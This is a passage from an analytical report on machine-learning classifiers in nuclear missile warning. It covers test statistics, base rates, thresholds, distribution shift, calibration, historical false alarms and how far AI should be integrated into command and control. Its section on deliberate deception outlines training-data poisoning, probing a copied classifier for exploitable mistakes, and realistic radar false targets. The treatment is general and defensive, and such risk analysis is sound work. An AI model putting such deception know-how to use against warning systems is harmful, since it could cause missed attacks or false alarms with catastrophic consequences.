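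One possible explanation is that the project uses "real event" more narrowly than "launch", for example to mean a launch that crews must formally report. Another is that the 6,500 events and the ratio of 1,200 to one come from different stages of the processing. The ratio can't apply to every launch in Everstine's count, because 800 real events a month would then come with almost a million false tracks, or about one every three seconds. No public definition establishes whether either explanation is right. The estimate of five real events a month therefore depends on the assumption that the two published figures describe the same set of tracks.

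### What a clean test can show

The study's most reassuring result is that the classifier discarded no real event, but how reassuring that is depends on how many real tracks the study included.

After a classifier detects *n* real missiles without a miss, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This result is called the rule of three. If the cases are independent, a classifier that misses a fraction *p* of real missiles has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of detecting all *n*. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that make this chance less than 5%, and it equals 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*.

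The number of real tracks in the false-track study is not public. If the study had the same mix as ordinary operations, its 100,000 tracks included about 83 real ones, and the rule gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 3/83, or about 3.6%. At five real events a month, software with that miss rate would miss about two a year. The true rate may be far lower, and could even be close to zero. But a test with no misses in 83 real tracks is too small to separate a superb classifier from a mediocre one. Software that missed one missile in every 100 would still have a 43% chance of catching all 83.

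The study may have been stronger than this, because developers often add extra examples of a rare category and Northrop had an archive to draw on. With 1,000 real tracks the limit would fall to 0.3%, and with 10,000 to 0.03%. The study may also have been weaker if the developers trained the classifier on four-fifths of a natural mix and tested it on the rest. The test would then have included only about 17 real tracks, and the limit would rise to about 16%.

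The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Missiles often arrive in barrages, and Grim credits the warning unit with helping to defend against more than 500 Iranian missiles and other attack vehicles over two years. If 83 tracks came from one night's barrage, all from the same type of missile in the same weather, they would be closer to a single case repeated 83 times. None of the real tracks came from a nuclear attack on the United States.

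The study gave a much more precise measure of the time operators saved than of the risk of missing a missile, because almost all the tracks in its data were false. Any early-warning test that uses natural data is likely to have the same problem.

### Why more testing does not settle it

By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 real tracks without a miss to show that a classifier misses fewer than one missile in 1,000. Collecting that many would take 46 years at five a month, or three years at the 1,000 launches a year in the Lockheed estimate. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take three million real tracks, or 3,000 years of launches even at the faster pace.

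False alarms are much more common than missile attacks, but serious ones are also rare. To be confident that a component will produce a false report of a major attack less than once a century, a government would, by the same arithmetic, have to watch it run for three centuries without one. Running many copies on the same data would not shorten the wait, because they would all make the same mistakes.

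Engineers in other fields met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that no statistical method can in practice establish the reliability of software whose failure can kill people, because the standard methods require far too much testing. Civil aviation usually aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one test rig, or 342 years on a thousand rigs that each test different conditions.

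Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults during development and extend that trend into the future. They found that these models still require too much testing.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a second version can catch the first one's error. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in a million. But versions written by separate teams can fail on the same difficult case. To rule that out, testers would have to measure a joint failure rate of one in a million, which requires the extensive testing this approach was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the levels of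 reliability involved.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion partly through Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If testers have no firm idea of a program's reliability beforehand and it runs for some time without failing, they should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failure. After 83 clean tracks, the chance that the next 83 will also be clean is therefore roughly 50%. Testers with good reasons for confidence, such as a simple design that they can analyse, could start from a more favourable belief, but their final confidence would rest largely on those reasons and the test would add little.

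Ladkin (2005) concluded that nobody can demonstrate claims of ultra-low rates of dangerous failure and that it is best "simply to give them up".

The false-track classifier arguably doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls, because it is one filter among several. A missile that it rejects on one satellite might show up on another, and later on radar. A miss rate of 1%, or even 3.6%, might be tolerable if other parts of the system reliably catch the classifier's mistakes. The case for the classifier therefore depends on those other parts, and a clean test of the classifier is no evidence about them.

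Engineers can generate three million simulated missile tracks much faster than they could record three million real ones. However, an error-free test on simulated tracks is evidence that the classifier recognises real missiles only if someone shows that the simulation is accurate in rare and awkward cases, and nobody has the recordings needed to confirm this.

### What an alarm means

Even a component with known error rates does not tell its users how likely an attack is. For that they also need the base rate, which is how often attacks occur among all the occasions on which an alarm could sound. Bayes' rule combines the two:

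P(attack given alarm) = *d* × *b* / [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is the prior, the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm. The detection rate *d* is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and *f* is the chance of an alarm if there is none.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the prior chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm when there is no attack. Over 100 million such occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

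Suppose a classifier cuts false alarms by 80% without losing any detections. There would be about 20,000 false alarms and the same 990 real ones. An alarm would be about five times as likely to mean an attack, but about 95% of alarms would still be false.

The prior has a much greater effect than the classifier:

| Prior chance of attack | An alarm means attack (1 in 1,000 false-alarm chance) | An alarm means attack (after an 80% cut) |
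|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 98% |

With a prior of 1 in 100, perhaps in the middle of a war between nuclear powers, the same alarm would mean an attack 91% of the time. The sensors and software are the same in the top and bottom rows, so the difference comes entirely from how likely people thought an attack was before the alarm sounded.

Those beliefs have no good statistical basis, because no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Officials have to estimate the prior probability of one from politics, intelligence and the other side's behaviour. An error in that estimate can outweigh any improvement in the software. If officials in a tense week think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will believe an alarm has a 91% chance of being right when it has a 1% chance. The false-alarm rate may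 rise in the same week, because a crisis also brings more exercises, military flights and missile tests.

Officials cannot safely ignore peacetime alarms, even though almost all of them are false. The alarm in the top row raises the estimated chance of attack nearly a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is a good reason to look harder, for instance with a second sensor whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, but a very poor reason to fire.

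The Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real event is also a base rate, but for the chance that a track is a missile. The chance that a track is part of an attack on the United States is far smaller, because most real missiles that the satellites detect are tests or weapons aimed at someone else. Data from ordinary operations can help to measure the first chance but not the second, because the archive contains no such attack.

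### Moving the threshold

The table gives rough numbers for the threshold trade-off in a hypothetical study of 100,000 tracks, 83 of them real, in which developers try three thresholds. The first row follows the published result, and the other two are invented.

| Threshold | False tracks removed | False tracks left | Real missiles missed | False tracks per real missile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
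| Low | 80% | about 20,000 | 0 | 241 |
| Middle | 95% | about 5,000 | 2 | 62 |
| High | 99% | about 1,000 | 8 | 13 |

The high threshold would make the operators' work far easier, but it would also remove almost one real missile in ten. The 80% reduction therefore probably reflects the developers' caution as much as the algorithm's power. They may have been able to remove many more false tracks but decided not to because they would have lost a real one.

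The classifier may have discarded no real event only because of how its developers set the threshold. They could guarantee zero misses by placing it just below the lowest score among the real tracks. The result would still have some value if they trained the scoring formula on other tracks. With 83 real tracks, the next one would then have a 1 in 84 chance of scoring lower than all of them, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would still be about 3.6%. If they also used the same 83 tracks for training, neither figure would hold, because the formula would already be fitted to those missiles. The public descriptions of the study do not cover how the developers set the threshold.

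In principle, the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If the score is an accurate probability and missing a missile is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should keep any track whose probability is above 1/(*R* + 1). For *R* = 1,000 this is about 0.1%, barely above the 1 in 1,201 chance that a randomly chosen track is real. A classifier set this way should keep many tracks that are almost certainly false.

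But the value of *R* changes along the warning chain. A false track takes a minute of an operator's attention, while a false report of an attack could lead a president who is considering launch under attack to start a war. A threshold sensible for showing tracks on an operator's screen would be reckless for sending a message to the president, even if the same software gives both the same label.

Better sensors still face this trade-off, and they can make it harder to sort real missiles from false tracks. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," Stengel told C4ISRNET. Some of the increase comes from noise. A hypothetical sensor with a million pixels, each read once a second, takes about 86 billion readings a day. If its random noise follows a bell curve and software flags any reading more than five standard deviations above average, noise alone will produce about 25,000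 false detections a day. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 standard deviations, to catch a slightly dimmer missile, raises that number to about 290,000. Tracking software can then discard most of these, since random flashes seldom line up into a plausible path, but it has to sort through nearly 12 times as many.

A sensor with less noise would avoid that increase, but it would also detect faint heat sources that older sensors could not. These are real objects or events on the ground and in the air, and they may last long enough to form tracks. The system must distinguish the dimmest missiles from them. Where the two groups overlap, any threshold that catches more missiles will also let in more clutter.

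The Space Force is continuing to make its missile-warning systems more sensitive. SciTec advertises FORGE's increased sensitivity, and Space Systems Command has designed its next generation of satellites to detect faster and dimmer missiles. The first of these satellites was ready for launch in January 2026. The Pentagon also plans large constellations in lower orbits, which will send back much more data. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, a manager quoted in Sodders's article on FORGE, said the older ground system alone was not meant to process the amount of data operators now receive. If the number of false tracks grew fivefold, an 80% cut would leave operators with as many as before.

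### Which error a state fears more

No government can derive *R* from data, because *R* is a judgement about how bad each mistake would be. Governments in different positions have reason to make that judgement differently.

A state with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate if its warning system misses an enemy launch. It can wait for confirmation, and a false alarm that leads it to launch nuclear weapons may be the worse error. A state whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground has more to fear from a missed launch, because it might lose the ability to respond. Its engineers would have reason to set a lower alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

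There is little public evidence of whether each country worries more about false alarms or missed attacks. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, presents removing false positives as one of the more natural early uses of deep learning in the American system. Its main example, however, is radiology software that learns to miss fewer cancers, which reduces the opposite error. For China, the thesis cites a 2018 article by the analyst Lora Saalman, *Fear of False Negatives*, whose title identifies missed attacks as the concern. That concern fits a country that long had a small arsenal and has since built the means to fire on warning. But the article is one foreign analyst's reading, predates much of China's recent build-up, and does not show how Chinese engineers set any threshold.

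Preferences also vary within one country's forces. The Strategic Command manual, for example, sets a looser standard for regional commanders. Lieutenant General David Miller, then head of Space Operations Command, said that in many cases his crews provide "the only warning our allies and forward-deployed forces get". A false alarm sends soldiers at a base within range of Iranian missiles to a shelter for a few unnecessary minutes, but a missed launch can kill them.

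## Unfamiliar events and deliberate deception

A classifier's test score applies only to cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The shift can be mild, as when a satellite records a familiar missile through thicker haze, or severe, as when a state fires a weapon that didn't exist when engineers collected the training data.

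No one has recordings of a nuclear attack to check an early-warning system against. Developers in most other fields can collect real cases over time. A hospital, for example, can check a program for reading scans against thousands of its own patients within a year. Developers of early-warning systems must rely on substitutes. Missile tests involve real foreign weapons, but usually only a few at a time, in peacetime and often from known sites. Space launches are common, but those rockets are heading for orbit. Regional wars supply real barrages, mostly of shorter-range missiles. Simulation can fill the remaining gaps, but only those the engineers have thought of. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one.

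The gap is wider at some stages of warning than at others. A missile burns the same fuel in an attack as in a test, so its plume should look much the same from space. An attack would differ in the number of missiles, where they came from, and the condition of the sensors, which an attacker might try to damage first. A component that only detects rockets should therefore be more reliable than one that distinguishes attacks from everything else.

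### Confident and wrong

The toy classifier described earlier scored a source on its steadiness (*a*), its resemblance to a known rocket burn (*b*) and its upward acceleration (*c*). Suppose a state builds a missile whose motor burns in an unusual pattern and which climbs slowly at first, so that *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2. Then *z* = 2.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 5 = −1.5, and the score is 0.18. Read as a probability, this means an 82% chance that the source is not a missile. The formula has no term for whether the source resembles anything in the training data, so it produces a score as usual.

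Flight paths can be unfamiliar too. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) discusses reports that China combined this approach with a hypersonic glide vehicle in an August 2021 test, though there are doubts that the vehicle was a true glider. A typical glider would have to pull up at an altitude of about 50 km, lose more than a kilometre per second of speed, and then fly on horizontally. Infrared satellites should detect the launch, but the rocket's early flight could resemble that of a satellite launch, and a classifier trained only on ballistic missiles and satellite launches might well label it a satellite launch. The paper finds no compelling reason to deliver gliders this way. If governments agree, the weapon will stay rare and there will be few examples to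 train classifiers on.

Some of the clearest recent measurements of distribution shift come from recognising vehicles in radar images, a task with far more public data than missile warning. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart. It was right 96.8% of the time on images from the places where its training data came from, and 22.8% of the time on images from new places.

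Shaya then blanked out parts of the images to find the reason. In a test that mixed images from all the locations, a network given only the ground around the vehicle still identified the vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. It had learned which vehicles had been parked where. This hurt accuracy at new locations, where hiding the background raised it from 22.8% to 30.8%. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

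The same thing could happen in missile warning without anyone noticing. If most recordings of one foreign missile come from a single test range, a classifier could learn the range's terrain and usual weather along with the missile. It would do well in every test that used those recordings, but might do badly when the missile was launched from a forest road or a submarine.

Retraining, which Northrop Grumman planned for its false-track classifier, can cover a new weapon only after someone has observed it, and the first observation could be an attack. Retraining can also have side effects. Shaya tested a network that had training images of most vehicle types at a certain viewing angle but lacked them for a few. When the nearest angle in the training images of those few types was 45 degrees away, the network classified 9.0% of their images correctly, compared with 22.4% when it had no training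 images of any type at the new angle. It assigned most of their images to types it had seen at that angle. By analogy, fresh data on nine missiles could make a tenth harder to recognise.

Spreading the training data over more angles did not make up for the lack of close examples either. With the amount of data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. These percentages are for ground vehicles and don't carry over to missiles, but they show how far a high score can fall when only the viewpoint or the surroundings change.

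### Learning from simulation

Public research on classifying missiles and warheads relies heavily on simulated data. In an early example, *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, Resch trained a neural network to distinguish a warhead from surrounding debris by how its infrared signal changed over several seconds. The network identified the warhead in 97% of 90 simulated scenarios.

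Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, tried a harder version. They simulated the heat signals of eight classes of object in space, mainly cones and cylinders that either wobbled around their direction of flight or tumbled. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, a radar study, uses similar shapes to represent ballistic targets. Each of the 5,120 heat signals lasted 80 seconds, and the researchers tested their network on trajectories kept out of training. It was right 86.2% of the time. When they added random noise with a tenth of the signal's power, its accuracy on the same objects fell to 68.8%, and the next-best method reached 56.6%.

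The simulation may also have let the network classify objects by surface material instead of motion. All the wobbling objects had the same grey paint, while the tumbling ones had other surfaces, such as bare aluminium or black paint, and surface material affects how an object warms and cools. The network did confuse some objects with different coatings, so it can't have relied on surface material alone. But a real warhead could have any coating, and the team left tests on measured data to future work.

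High scores on simulated data are common, but they mainly measure how well a network has learned the simulator. *GURU* (2026) describes a classifier for satellite manoeuvres whose developers used about 200,000 simulated records because labelled real events were scarce. For every type of manoeuvre, its precision (the share of its reports that are right) and recall (the share of manoeuvres it finds) were between 0.95 and 1.00. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) likewise uses a simulated flight path to develop a program that predicts where a manoeuvring missile will go.

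Radar researchers can measure how much accuracy a network loses by training on simulated images, because they have real images to test on. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews several attempts at such training. One team trained a standard network on simulated images and got 65% of real ones right. Another combined several techniques to reach almost 95%, but later work found that accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable scenario. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues used two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways, to make a network less likely to learn the quirks of either. They reached almost 88% on real images.

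So a classifier can learn a good deal about the real world from simulation, and engineers are getting better at training classifiers this way. *Physics-Based Synthetic Training for Automatic Target Detection in Radar Imaging* reports that features learned from simulated echoes were still recognisable in measurements from three radar systems. However, an echo that looked like a target did not always correspond to a separate physical object, which would matter for a system that had to count incoming missiles. Both the 95% and the 66% also came from tests on real images, and engineers have no equivalent data from a nuclear attack.

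### Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

Wrong labels would be less dangerous if a model's confidence fell whenever its inputs were unfamiliar. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the tracks it scores at 0.8 should turn out to be missiles.

Engineers can adjust the scores after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides *z* by a constant chosen using spare data. If the constant is 2, a *z* of 2.6 gives a score of 0.79 instead of 0.93. This reduces overconfidence, but it applies the same correction to every track, so it can't single out unfamiliar tracks or change how the tracks are ranked.

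Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures that they had degraded with simulated cloud and other effects. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about two percentage points on clear images. In fairly heavy cloud, it grew to 44 points for models pretrained on images of the Earth and 25 points for general image models. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models remained so confident that a rule to withhold uncertain answers would have withheld almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models solved the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error in severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

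More encouragingly, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models keep their calibration much better than older ones when images are distorted or unusual. But the tests used general photographs, and the later satellite study used data closer to what a warning sensor records. A component trained on an archive of missile tracks would also have learned from a far narrower range of data than these large models.

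Another option is to add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Most such programs look for one of two signs, either that the classifier is unsure which label to choose or that its internal description of the input is far from anything in training. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither sign means that an input is new. A program trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an aeroplane shares a feature that the program associates with dogs, the program can label it a dog with full confidence.

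Their experiments support the argument. In one, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's internal description separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn how a dog differs from a cat. In another, they set detectors based on uncertainty to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average these also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

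Those proportions would cause problems in a warning centre. If the centre examined 6,500 ordinary events a month, a detector set this way would flag about 325 of them, or 11 a day, and could still miss more than half of the new objects. The hardest to detect would be those that closely resemble something familiar, such as a modified version of a known missile. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, found that models often give such inputs unjustifiably high confidence. Where new and old cases overlap completely in the data, no method can separate them, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general.

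Developers can also train a classifier with an extra "none of the above" category. Li and colleagues found that this works when the new cases resemble the examples in that category, and fails otherwise. Their network, trained with cups and skyscrapers in that category, handled bottles and cans well but not hamsters. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving*, a review of software that sorts radar signals by source, lists a similar problem as still open: on the battlefield, existing models may assign signals from a new radar to a known class.

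Detectors of unfamiliar input are most useful for catching crude departures, such as a dead row of pixels or a reading outside the physical range. Agahi suggests using AI to spot unusual sensor patterns that point to faulty equipment. Detectors could do this well because equipment tends to fail in ways that engineers have seen before. However, operators could not tell from a flag alone whether the cause was a broken sensor or a new weapon, and they would have to treat the two very differently.

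### Five false alarms

Past false alarms are a rough test of how much a trained classifier might help. Declassified memos and government audits document the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 well. The usual accounts of the other three come largely from press reports, interviews and later histories, so their details are less certain.

| Alarm | Cause | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | A new American radar picked up echoes from the rising moon | Sensing |
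| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data simulating an attack entered the live system | After the sensors |
| NORAD, May and June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | After the sensors |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | A satellite system took sunlight on clouds for missiles | Sensing |
| Russia, January 1995 | A radar detected a real scientific rocket from Norway | Warning of the launch did not reach the radar crew |

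At Thule, the radar worked but the processing failed. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile 5,000 km away takes about three hundredths of a second. By the usual account, the designers had not allowed for echoes that arrived so late, so the computer matched them to later pulses and placed the source much closer than it was. A classifier would probably not have helped that night, because the station was new and had little data of its own. After a few weeks of moonrises, a classifier could have learned the pattern, but a written rule to reject echoes from beyond a certain distance does the same job, and engineers can check it.

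The 1983 false alarm is the strongest example in favor of using a classifier. According to Messmer, unusual sunbeams passing through clouds caused the Soviet system to report five American missiles. A network trained on many such reflections might have rejected them. But the system was new, and the lack of experience that misled its designers would also have left few examples to train on, so a classifier could have made the same mistake. In the toy formula, a steady, brightening reflection with values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.93.

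A high score would also have looked like extra evidence, but it would have added none because it would have come from the same infrared data. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) reports that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later recalled that the satellites had reported the rockets with "the highest degree of certainty". Petrov doubted the warning partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. A classifier that judges tracks one at a time cannot use that clue, so it could give each of the five a high score.

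A classifier could have done the most harm during the 1979 false alarm. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wrote in 1981 that someone had "inadvertently injected" test data into the operational warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the better-known version, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Either way, the sensors had detected nothing, and radar sites reported no sign of an attack. NORAD spent four months on tests and analysis to establish the cause (NORAD, 1980).

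Developers would have to use simulations to train a classifier to recognize a large attack, and the 1979 test data simulated a large attack. The test data might therefore have resembled the classifier's training examples more closely than a real attack would, and received a very high score. A detector of unfamiliar input might have failed to flag them for the same reason. The useful protection is to keep test data physically separate from live data, or to label them so that no display can mix the two.

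The problem recurred on a smaller scale four months later. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), engineers were running simulations at a West Coast radar site that was not yet operational when the system matched a simulated target to a real one. NORAD convened a conference about a minute later. Developers might now use machine learning for a narrow task like matching detections to objects, but even a more accurate matcher would still have received a simulated target as input.

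In 1980, a fault in the equipment that carried messages caused three false warnings in two weeks. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that investigators had traced all three to one multiplexer, a device that combines several streams of data, in NORAD's computer system. The first warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and the second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. GAO (1985) later blamed a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures.

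A track classifier would have made no difference, because the false numbers appeared after the sensor data had been processed. It could have classified every track correctly while the screens at other command posts showed an attack. In 1981 the GAO described a much simpler remedy, which was to check outgoing messages for errors. A computer can do this by adding a short code calculated from the message's contents. If a digit changes on the way, the code no longer matches.

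Brown's memo also gives a reason to doubt that a system trained on past mistakes will catch similar ones. After the 3 June alarm, engineers changed the program to recognise the error if it recurred. A similar error occurred three days later, and the change "did not immediately identify" it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the second batch of false data as almost identical to the first. Some bomber crews had started their engines before officials contained the alarm.

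Sankaran has proposed using past false alerts to train a program that would argue that a warning is a false alarm. There may be more training data than the famous cases suggest. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". But their causes have ranged from radar echoes off the moon to a bad chip, and a program trained on them would be most reliable when a past cause recurs. Li and colleagues' experiment with the extra category also suggests this. The proposal makes more sense if the program also checks each warning against independent facts, such as whether an exercise is under way or another sensor has detected anything.

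Even a perfect detector would not have prevented the false alarm over the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Russian radar crews reportedly thought that the rocket, a large one launched to study the northern lights, resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had given Russia advance diplomatic notice of the launch, but the notice did not reach the crews. A classifier that labelled the object as a rocket would have been correct, but one with a "submarine-launched missile" category might have chosen that label and made matters worse. A list of announced launches beside the radar display would have been more useful than a better classifier.

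### When someone is trying to cause the error

Deception is a form of distribution shift in which an opponent chooses how the inputs differ from the data used to train and test a component. Ordinary test results are a poor guide to performance against deception because they measure average performance. A classifier that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 could still fail repeatedly if an opponent can find the remaining case and reproduce it.

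Most attackers would want the defender to miss a launch or recognise it late. Few states would gain from convincing a nuclear-armed rival that it was under attack, because the rival might fire. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight could have reason to cause a false alarm, so defenders have to consider that error as well as missed or late detection.

A missile launch is hard to disguise because a large rocket gives off a great deal of heat. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes a boost phase of three minutes and explains that a missile can release its warhead and decoys immediately afterwards. By then, infrared satellites should have seen the plume. Decoys are therefore a greater problem for radars, and for missile defences that have to choose what to shoot at, than for detecting a launch. They could still make an attack look larger than it is, which could affect how a president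 responds.

False signals are a more direct threat to radar. *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* explains that modern electronic equipment can create highly realistic false targets, which may cause false alarms or missed detections. It proposes a classifier that identifies the type of interference so that the radar can adapt. This helps against known types of interference, but a new type would again present the problem of unfamiliar input.

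An opponent may also influence the training data. Someone with access to a contractor's files could alter labels or recordings, and a few changes among 100,000 tracks would be hard to find by eye. Defenders can record where each example came from, restrict who can change it, and test each new version of the model on separate data that the people who train it never handle before accepting it. These precautions do not address the fact that foreign governments produce most of the events in the archive. A state decides which missiles it tests, when and from where, and could fire them differently in a war.

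Shaya's experiment can also be used to check for one kind of weakness. If a classifier can still identify an object after testers have removed the object from the picture, it is relying on the surroundings, and an opponent may be able to mislead it without disguising the object. The test is cheap, and a buyer could require it before accepting a component.

Whether a narrow AI component is easier to deceive than a team of people depends on the kind of deception. A fixed classifier treats the same input the same way every time, so an opponent who obtained a copy, or built a good imitation, could look for its mistakes in private. A trick that worked at one station would work at every station running the same version. People are less predictable, and they can also ask for data from another sensor or wonder why a supposed attack makes no political sense.

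That reliance on context is also a weakness. A government can hide preparations for an attack behind an announced exercise, or make a harmless launch look threatening by staging it during a crisis. People who expect an attack may read weak signals as strong ones. A track classifier has no access to the political context, so it can't be misled by it, and it is unaffected by fatigue. No public experiment seems to have compared people and classifiers on missile-warning data, but this reasoning suggests that a narrow component is easier than a person to fool with a carefully shaped signal and harder to fool with a false context.

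A team that uses a classifier could combine the strengths of people and software, but only if people can see what the software has rejected. In an interview with C4ISRNET, Northrop's John Stengel said the false-track software still presents a doubtful track to the operator for a decision. With that design, an opponent trying to hide a missile has to fool both the classifier and the operator. If a later version removed rejected tracks from the screen to save time, fooling the classifier would be enough.

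## Degrees of integration

A classifier that hides a track can do more harm than one that only labels it, even if both run the same code, because the two differ in their degree of integration. This covers how close a component's output is to a nuclear decision, how much authority the component has, and how tightly it connects to other systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra says that AI has long been part of NC3 and that the central debate is about how much further to integrate it. The degree of integration combines the answers to at least four questions, and a component can look safe on one and dangerous on another.

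### Four questions

Extra steps between a component's output and a nuclear decision help only if someone at each step can catch an error. Suppose four people review a false alarm in turn, and each has an independent, even chance of spotting it. Only one false alarm in 16 gets past all four. If three of them pass every alarm on without checking it, half get through. If the software wrongly discards a real missile, adding reviewers doesn't help, because they have nothing to review.

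A component may be allowed to inform people by adding to what they see, filter what they see by removing something, recommend a course of action, or act without anyone's approval. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) similarly divides military decision-support tools into descriptive tools that organise data, predictive tools that forecast events and prescriptive tools that recommend actions. It has no separate category for filtering, although organising data often means leaving some out. SIPRI also warns that the way a tool presents information can lead people to escalate even when the tool recommends nothing.

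AI components differ in how tightly they connect to other systems. In a loose connection, an officer reads a screen and telephones someone. In a tight one, the output goes straight into another program, which uses it before anyone has looked at it. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as "tightly coupled", with a detected launch feeding the software that assesses the situation, which in turn feeds the list of targets. One wrong track could therefore appear on three displays, and a hurried official might mistake them for three separate confirmations.

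**Can anyone notice and correct an error before it takes effect?** In Blair's timetable, warning teams report at minute 4, radars detect the missile between minutes 10 and 15, and the president's deliberation ends at minute 17. If the satellite warning was false, the radar check would leave between two and seven minutes to correct it.

If software discarded the satellite tracks of a real attack, the first warning would come from radar, 9 to 14 minutes late. If every later step took as long as before, US land-based missiles would leave their silos between minutes 29 and 41. Russian warheads would begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30, so the option to launch under attack would be mostly gone. For this to happen, the filter would have to discard the tracks of nearly all the attacking missiles, which is plausible mainly if they shared some feature absent from its training data.

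The time available also depends on the country. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch on warning, while France has no such policy and India typically stores warheads away from their launchers. French or Indian officials would therefore have more time after the same wrong output. SIPRI also puts China in the slower group, but evidence that China has built the means to fire before the first incoming warhead explodes casts some doubt on this.

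### A ladder of uses

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on the Washington think tank's roundtable of more than 60 specialists. The specialists sorted nuclear uses of AI into eight functions, from weapons research to the direction of forces, and agreed that the risks varied greatly. But a single function can include software with very different powers, so the ladder below sorts uses mainly by what the software is allowed to do and how close it is to a decision. The ladder is a simplification, and no government uses it.

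| Rung | Authority | Steps before a nuclear decision | Chance to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Informs | Outside the warning chain | Usually days or weeks |
| Labelling tracks | Informs | Many | Minutes, for anyone who looks at the track |
| Hiding tracks | Filters | Many | Only if another sensor picks up the missile |
| Fusing data into an assessment | Informs | Few | Minutes, if users can see the separate sources |
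| Recommending a response | Recommends | One | Minutes, if someone thinks of a better option |
| Changing alert levels automatically | Acts | Few | Commanders can cancel the change, but not a rival's reaction to it |
| Launching automatically | Acts | None | None |

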